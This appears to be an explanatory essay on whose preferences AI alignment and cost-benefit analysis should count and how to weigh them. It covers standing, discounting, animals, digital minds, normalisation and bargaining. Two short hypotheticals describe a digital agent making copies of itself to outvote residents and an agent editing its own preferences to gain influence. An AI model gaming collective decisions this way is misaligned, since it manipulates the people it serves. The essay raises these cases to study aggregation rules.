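*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how strongly systems should follow the current values of a whole population, rather than one user, when the environment and people's values keep changing. The way people are asked what they want can also affect their answers. In an experiment described in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers asked people which path a vehicle should take. When the researchers worded the question to suit a particular mathematical model of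 preference, people's answers fitted that model better than a control group's did. A designer can therefore influence the recorded preferences without changing what happens to anyone, although the experiment doesn't show that anyone's wants changed.

### Making copies to gain weight

Zinke notes in passing that the preference adjustment machine could raise the total further by creating new people whose preferences it can satisfy. An agent that can copy itself could use the same method to get its way. Suppose 50 residents of a town want a fountain and one digital resident wants a statue, and all of them feel equally strongly. The fountain wins by 50 to 1. If the digital resident makes 59 copies of itself before the vote, the statue wins by 60 to 50.

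Averaging utility instead of totalling it does not change the result. If each resident gets 1 unit of utility from the monument they prefer and 0 from the other, the average is now 60/110 for the statue and 50/110 for the fountain. We also cannot attribute the copies' preferences to error, since each copy may know all the facts and want the statue on reflection.

The town could make the 60 share the single vote that the original had. This works for the monument, but it would be a bad way to measure their welfare. If each copy can suffer, 60 of them in pain are surely worse than one, yet at a sixtieth of the normal weight each, their pain would count only as much as one person's. A sum of self-regarding utilities counts each copy's pain in full but leaves out their wish for a statue, because that wish isn't about their own lives.

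But copying can still be advantageous when the copies want something for themselves. If the town divides its electricity equally, the original gets 1/51 of the supply before copying, while the original and its copies together get 60/110 afterward. The residents could reply that whoever makes a copy must provide for it out of their own share. That would remove the incentive but leave each copy with 1/60 of 1/51 of the supply, and the copies did not choose to be made. Parents also bring new claimants into the world, and few people think their children should have to live on a fraction of one person's share.

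A child takes many years to reach voting age and may then disagree with its parents, whereas a copy agrees with its maker from the start. The better reason to discount the copies' votes, though, is that someone created them in order to win. Agreement alone isn't enough, since two strangers with identical opinions get two votes. The case for discounting weakens as the copies lead separate lives, and a copy that has come to prefer fountains after twenty years has as good a case for its own vote as anyone. A town that wanted copies to share a vote at first and gain separate ones later would need to adopt the rule before anyone made copies, because afterwards the original and its 59 copies could outvote the other 50 residents.

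## Whose preferences enter the sum, and with what weight?

The town that argued over copies of a digital resident already had a list of residents and had to decide how to extend it. Every sum of utilities needs a list of the beings whose preferences it includes, and those beings are said to have standing. Economists took the word from law, where only some people may bring a case to court. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, thought that analysts had paid too little attention to whose benefits they counted. Their hard cases included foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals.

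There are several ways to give someone standing. The person can take part in the decision, or analysts can count the person's preferences. If a being can't express preferences, analysts can count its welfare, or someone it did not choose can represent it. For example, a foreign student may have no vote on a new bus route, but an analyst can ask what she would pay for it. A baby can't vote or answer, but the analyst can still count the baby's health.

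*Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) divides the problem into where (which territory the analysis covers), who (which people there have standing) and what (which of their preferences count). According to the paper, most government agencies give only permissive or vague guidance. A thief who lives in the country usually has standing, so the dispute is over which of his preferences count.

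### Does a thief's gain count?

Suppose a thief takes a bicycle worth £200 to its owner and £80 to him. The theft lowers total welfare by £120 if we count his gain and by £200 if we do not. Spending £150 to prevent one such theft is therefore worthwhile only if we ignore his gain.

*Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli 2021) traces the dispute to the economist Gary Becker, who counted offenders' gains in his 1968 model of crime. Becker saw crime as one more activity that harms other people, like pollution. George Stigler objected in 1970 that society does not value the pleasure someone gets from murder or arson. Lewin and Trumbull added in 1990 that when we call conduct criminal, we have already judged that it has no social value. David Friedman sided with Becker, arguing that if we first sort people into the deserving and the undeserving, we can't use economics to find out which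 rules are good, because we have assumed the answer.

If the only question is how hard to enforce an existing law, ignoring the thief's gain simply justifies more enforcement. Miceli thinks that whether we count such gains matters more when we decide what to forbid. Suppose 100 people want to play football on Sundays, which is worth 3 units to each, and the noise costs each of 200 neighbours 1 unit. The game raises total welfare by 100. But if the town bans it and then stops counting the players' enjoyment because it is illegal, the game appears to lower welfare by 200, which makes the ban look justified.

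Miceli draws on Ronald Coase's point that harm runs both ways. Cattle that trample a crop harm the farmer, but keeping the cattle out harms the rancher, and we can't call either of them the offender until we decide who has the right to use the land. Miceli's test case is civil disobedience, in which people who break an unjust law to protest it deny that they are doing wrong, so we can't dismiss their gains on the grounds that the law is moral.

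*Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?* treats disputes about standing as disputes about rights. This suggests a sensible rule, which is to ignore the thief's gain while nobody questions the owner's right to the bicycle, and to count offenders' gains when the right itself is in question. The thief keeps his standing in both cases, as do the onlookers at the flogging.

### Foreigners

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its official guide to appraising public spending, counts effects on all UK residents. It excludes visitors and potential residents, though analysts may sometimes include people abroad, such as service personnel posted overseas. For proposals to give aid to another country, analysts also count costs and benefits to the people there.

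Residence can be an awkward test of whose preferences should count. In *Defining Regional “Standing” for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, Dobes imagines a cyclone shelter in an area popular with foreign tourists. A country would be unlikely to turn tourists away in a storm, so it seems odd to ignore them when deciding how big the shelter should be. But counting visitors can distort choices between projects. Australian officials told Dobes and his colleagues that they count the time everyone saves on a road from an airport, because they can't tell residents from visitors. This favours city projects over rural ones, which fewer visitors use.

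Other writers have proposed different boundaries. According to Dobes, the economist Richard Zerbe would count only people who have a right to sue in the country's courts. Canadians who breathe fumes from an American factory can't sue there, so an American analysis would ignore their losses. In *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?* (1990), Trumbull looked for answers in the basic values behind the method, and Dobes reports that he was willing to ignore national borders. Whittington and MacRae replied that this was unworkable, because an analyst could go on tracing effects without limit. But that problem is a reason to stop tracing effects when they become small, and a border is often a poor guide to where that happens.

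People without standing can still affect the total if people with standing care about them. Suppose a factory is worth 50 units to Americans and harms Canadians by 200, and Americans would give up 30 units to spare them. If we count only Americans but include their concern for Canadians, the factory raises welfare by 20. If we count only Americans' self-regarding utilities, it raises welfare by 50. If we give Canadians standing too and count everyone's self-regarding utilities, it lowers welfare by 150.

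Circular A-4, the White House's instructions for analysing regulations, has changed with the government. The 2003 version told agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report foreign effects separately. A 2023 revision changed the spatial scope of analysis, as ExecutiveGov reported, and gave agencies more room to include global effects. The Trump administration has since rescinded the revision, according to Langer's article *Why Rescinding Biden's Circular A-4 Was a Victory for Accountability*, which welcomes the decision.

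Whether an analysis counts damage abroad can decide whether a climate rule passes. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, $20 of it at home, a rule that costs $50 per tonne passes only if the analysis counts global damage. Dobes notes that Australian states generally use a carbon price that is probably based on global damage, even though they otherwise claim to count only their own residents.

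### Future people

In *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, Zerbe (2018) adds that analysts must decide over what period to count people's preferences. The Green Book recommends assessing roads and railways over 60 years, so many of the people who benefit will not have been born when the government makes its decision. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends discounting future benefits, including theirs, at 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years and at lower rates after that, so a benefit worth £100 in 30 years counts as about £36 today. That recommendation predates Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report that HM Treasury commissioned after several stakeholders raised concerns about discounting.

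Most of this discount doesn't give later people's welfare less weight. Part of it is there because later generations are expected to be richer and so gain less from an extra pound. Another part, 1.0 per cent a year in the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting*, allows for catastrophes that could prevent the benefit from arriving. But the guidance also includes 0.5 per cent a year for pure time preference, which reduces the value of a benefit only because it comes later. If that rate stayed constant, a person's welfare in 60 years would have about 74 per cent of the weight of the same welfare now.

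People are often impatient about their own lives, and a government may want to respect that impatience. But one person's wish to take a holiday this year rather than next is no reason to give less weight to someone who will be born in 2070.

### Animals and artificial minds

If being born later is a poor reason to exclude someone, we may ask whether being human matters either. Three rules for membership give different answers:

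| Being | Has preferences | Has experiences | Belongs to the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in another country | yes | yes | not if the community is one country |
| Newborn baby | perhaps only simple ones | yes | yes |
| Hen | yes | probably | no |
| Clippy, if it feels nothing | yes | no | no |
| Digital resident who works and pays taxes | yes | unknown | yes, if the others accept it |

A rule that includes every being with preferences fits preference utilitarianism best, but it may include too much. We can describe a thermostat as preferring 20 degrees, or a plant as preferring light. If having a preference requires only behaviour that a utility function can describe, the rule includes both. We could require beliefs, plans or the ability to learn, or give simpler systems less weight, but the axioms for a utility function don't determine the cut-off.

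Including only beings with experiences excludes the thermostat for a better reason, which is that nothing can go well or badly from its point of view. Jeremy Bentham asked whether animals could suffer, and the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests. But we often don't know which beings have experiences. We could multiply the welfare a being would have if it had experiences by the probability that it does. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that shrimp feel pain, and that draining a pond would reduce the welfare of each of 10,000 shrimp by 0.1 units if they do. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 20 units, which outweighs a gain of 5 units to the pond's owner. With so many animals, the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

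Including only members of a community suits decisions that require everyone to keep an agreement. This explains why hens can't vote, but their pain may still matter.

We can use different tests for different purposes. Having experiences seems the best test for inclusion in a sum of self-regarding utilities, since such a sum measures how well lives go. Belonging to the community is a reasonable test for taking part in its decisions. Whittington and MacRae's list already allows for this distinction, because a being can have its welfare counted without having a vote.

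### Yudkowsky's proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, suggested a different boundary in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that an AI system powerful enough to determine humanity's future should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would start from all living humans and act where their extrapolated wishes agreed.

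One of his reasons was fairness. If programmers used only their own wishes, they would be seizing control of the future, and other groups would have a reason to fight them for it. "All living humans" is also a simple boundary that people can accept without first agreeing about ethics.

Yudkowsky thought animals could still be protected if they were left off the list of those whose preferences count. If someone would care about animals after learning more, her concern would affect the result. If other people would not share that concern, he thought it fair that she should have to use some of her own influence to protect animals, because the programmers have no special reason to side with her.

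If only human preferences count, animals get only as much protection as humans would choose to give them. Suppose 100 people have to decide whether to end a painful way of farming hens. On reflection, 30 of them would each value the change at 2 units, and the other 70 would each lose 1 unit because eggs would cost more. The total is 60 − 70 = −10, so the farming continues, even if the hens lose 500 units as a result. People who care about the hens also have less influence left for preferences about their own lives, which penalises them for their concern.

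Yudkowsky's answer also depends on counting other-regarding preferences, which are the hens' only protection. Future people similarly depend on the concern of whoever is alive when the system starts. If the extrapolation has no single answer, as with the cafeteria customer who had no fixed preference beneath the errors, the programmers' choices would affect the result no matter whose preferences were included.

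One argument for starting with a short list of those whose preferences count is that people could extend it later, whereas a long list might include artificial minds that could copy themselves and outvote everyone else. But if the short list leaves out animals, any harm done to them in the meantime would be just as hard to undo.

### Baum's three decisions

Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, used Yudkowsky's proposal as an example in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020). He argued that there is no single "view of society" for an AI system to follow, because the result depends on whose views count (standing), how they are identified (measurement), and how they are combined (aggregation). Baum held that designers have to make these three decisions at the start and can't leave them to the system. To ask people who should have standing, for example, the system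 would already need to know whom to ask.

The method of aggregation can change the result even if everyone agrees on who counts and what they prefer. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) give an example in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and both get 0 if they choose differently.

| Choice | First player | Second player | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
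|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A fair coin decides for both | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Bach has the highest sum, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, and the coin has the highest product. All three criteria treat the players alike. Stastny and colleagues worry that companies will train AI systems separately, using different criteria, and then have them negotiate. If one system insists on Bach because it has the highest sum and the other insists on Stravinsky because it is more equal, both end up with nothing.

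More recent work has not removed the need to decide who has standing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and agreed on by all the relevant stakeholders, rather than the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. That changes what we measure, but someone must still decide who the stakeholders are. In the same year, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and used some of the disagreements to revise its published rules. Only people can answer such a survey. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic also tells them to consider the welfare of non-human beings. This gives those beings a form of standing, but one that depends on what the company decides to write.

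### Putting utilities on one scale

Once we have listed the members, we must decide how much weight to give each one's utility. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine these weights, so we need a normalisation rule.

Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing a holiday together. Ann gives the mountains 100, the coast 20 and the city 0. Bob gives them 1, 10 and 0. Both scales are arbitrary. Range scaling gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Variance scaling divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the numbers typically lie from their average. The standard deviation depends on how likely each option is, so suppose Ann and Bob agree that the chances are 10 per cent for the mountains, 50 per cent for the coast and 40 per cent for the city.

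On the 0 to 1 scale, the standard deviation is about 0.28 for Ann and 0.49 for Bob. Dividing by these figures gives:

| Option | Ann, by range | Bob, by range | Sum | Ann, by variance | Bob, by variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Coast | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| City | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They go to the coast under range scaling and to the mountains under variance scaling. Ann most wants the mountains, which probably won't be chosen, so her utility varies little across the likely options, and variance scaling increases her utilities to compensate. If the three options were equally likely, the coast would win under both rules. It is hard to see why Ann should get more say about the mountains because they were an unlikely choice.

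Range scaling has some theoretical support. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed in 1999 that scaling each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then adding is the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms (described in Brandl 2020, *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*). Their axioms weaken the conditions that Kenneth Arrow used to prove that no satisfactory voting rule exists. Under one of Arrow's conditions, the ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose that two people choose among three options, the third of which is a compromise. The options give one person 1, 0 and α, and the other 0, 1 and α. Arrow's condition implies that the compromise must have the same place in the ranking for every α between 0 and 1. Under range scaling, it comes first if α is above 0.5 and last if α is below 0.5, which seems much more reasonable.

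Brandl extends the method to people who disagree about probabilities, by averaging their beliefs as well as adding their scaled utilities. His numbers fit a lawsuit over a house. Ann and Bob are each 90 per cent sure of winning, and each values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Ann values a settlement at 0.9 and Bob values it at 0.8, so Ann is indifferent between settling and going to trial, and Bob prefers a trial. But they can't both be right about who will win. Averaging their beliefs gives each a 50 per cent chance, so the total utility is 1 for a trial and 1.7 for the settlement.

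### Exaggeration

Range scaling rewards exaggeration. Ann, who prefers the mountains, could claim that the coast is as bad as the city. Her scaled utilities would then be 1, 0 and 0, the coast's total would fall to 1, and the mountains would win with 1.1. Bob could respond by claiming that the mountains are as bad as the city, producing a tie at 1. The sum would then no longer reflect how much either of them would mind the other's choice. An agent able to edit its own preferences could get the same result without lying, by making itself hate every option but its favourite.

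Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argued for variance scaling in 2013, thought it was less open to such exaggeration. Pushing some numbers to the extremes raises the standard deviation, which shrinks all of that person's scaled numbers. Honest reporting can then be a person's best strategy under idealised conditions, including that everyone agrees how likely the outcomes are. But the protection is limited if people know which options are in contention. By claiming that the mountains are as bad as the city, Bob would increase his scaled gap between the coast and the mountains from 1.8 to 2.0. His gap between the coast and the city would shrink slightly, but that wouldn't matter to him if the city had no chance of winning.

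Both rules also give every member a similar amount of influence, however little is at stake for them. If the only options for a hen are two perches and it slightly prefers one, range scaling gives that preference the same weight as a person's preference for life over death. We could avoid this by scaling over a wider set of options that includes the hen's death, but then the result depends on which terrible possibilities we include.

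### Bargaining and threats

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to divide the gains from an agreement that needs no common scale. The parties start from a fallback, which is what each will get if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the outcome with the highest product of their gains:

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the fallback utilities. If we double all of Bob's numbers, every product doubles and the same outcome wins. If we add a constant to them, it cancels out.

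Suppose Ann and Bob have £100 to divide, get nothing if they fail to agree, and have utilities proportional to money. If Ann gets £x, the product of their gains is x(100 − x), which is highest when they split the money equally. Now suppose Ann can destroy £40 of Bob's savings at no cost to herself, and will do so unless they agree. Bob now loses £40 if they fail to agree, so the product becomes x(140 − x), and Ann gets £70 and Bob £30. If she could destroy £100 of his savings, she would get the whole £100. Nash's method counts the savings Bob keeps as part of his gain from the agreement, so Ann gets more because she can destroy them.

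We could use an equal division as the fallback. Or we could exclude threats from the fallback, but we would then need to decide which acts are threats. A worker who refuses to work for low pay also makes the employer's fallback worse, but most people would not treat that like destroying someone's savings. The solution avoids comparing people's utilities, but it still requires a judgement about what each person may do to the others.

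Animals do badly in such a bargain because they have so little to offer or withhold. Suppose a cage gives the farmer 10 units and a hen 0, while a barn would give the farmer 9 and the hen 8. The barn has the higher total, 17 to 10. But without an agreement the farmer will use the cage, and the farmer would lose 1 unit by moving to the barn. The move wouldn't benefit both of them, so the hen stays in the cage. Someone who cares about the hen could pay the farmer to use the barn, but the hen would again depend on a human's concern.

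### Utility monsters and digital beneficiaries

Adding up utilities protects the hen, but it can also favour beings that gain far more from resources than anyone else. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a being, the utility monster, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The monster always gains much more than other people lose by giving things up for it, so utilitarianism seems to require them to give it everything.

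If utility means pleasure, the utility monster is a being with far more intense pleasures than ours. But if utility only represents preferences, the monster is undefined until we choose a scale, because preferences alone can't show that it wants food a million times as much as Ann does.

Suppose there are ten loaves. Ann's welfare is the square root of the number she eats, and the monster's is 100 times the number it eats. Total welfare is highest when the monster gets almost all the bread. If we rescale each one's welfare to run from 0 with no loaves to 1 with all ten, the total is highest when Ann gets 2.5 loaves and the monster gets 7.5. The monster still gets more because each extra loaf adds less to Ann's welfare than the one before, while the monster gains as much from the tenth loaf as from the first.

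Range scaling keeps the monster from dominating the sum, but it may also ignore real differences in suffering. If hunger hurts the monster 100 times as much as it hurts Ann, that seems a strong reason to feed the monster first. Supporters of range scaling have to defend it as a fair way to share influence, because it does not measure who suffers most.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe more realistic cases in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Digital minds might get more welfare than humans from the same resources because they run faster, cost less to keep alive, have stronger or more pleasant experiences, or want things that are easy to provide. They could also reproduce quickly by copying themselves.

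Range scaling would limit the weight of unusually strong preferences, but it would not remove digital minds' other advantages. Suppose a good year costs £10,000 for a human and £10 for a digital mind. Spending £10,000 on digital minds then buys 1,000 good years instead of one, even if each of those years counts no more than a human's. Their claim to the money is hard to dismiss if they already exist and will otherwise go without those years. But if nobody has made them yet, we can question whether adding good lives to the world is as important as helping people who are already here.

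Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise might satisfy nearly everyone. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, a utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans could still be very rich, but only if the economy grew enormously. Their share would be ten times everything they have now if the economy became 100,000 times larger, but only 1 per cent of what they have now if it became 100 times larger.
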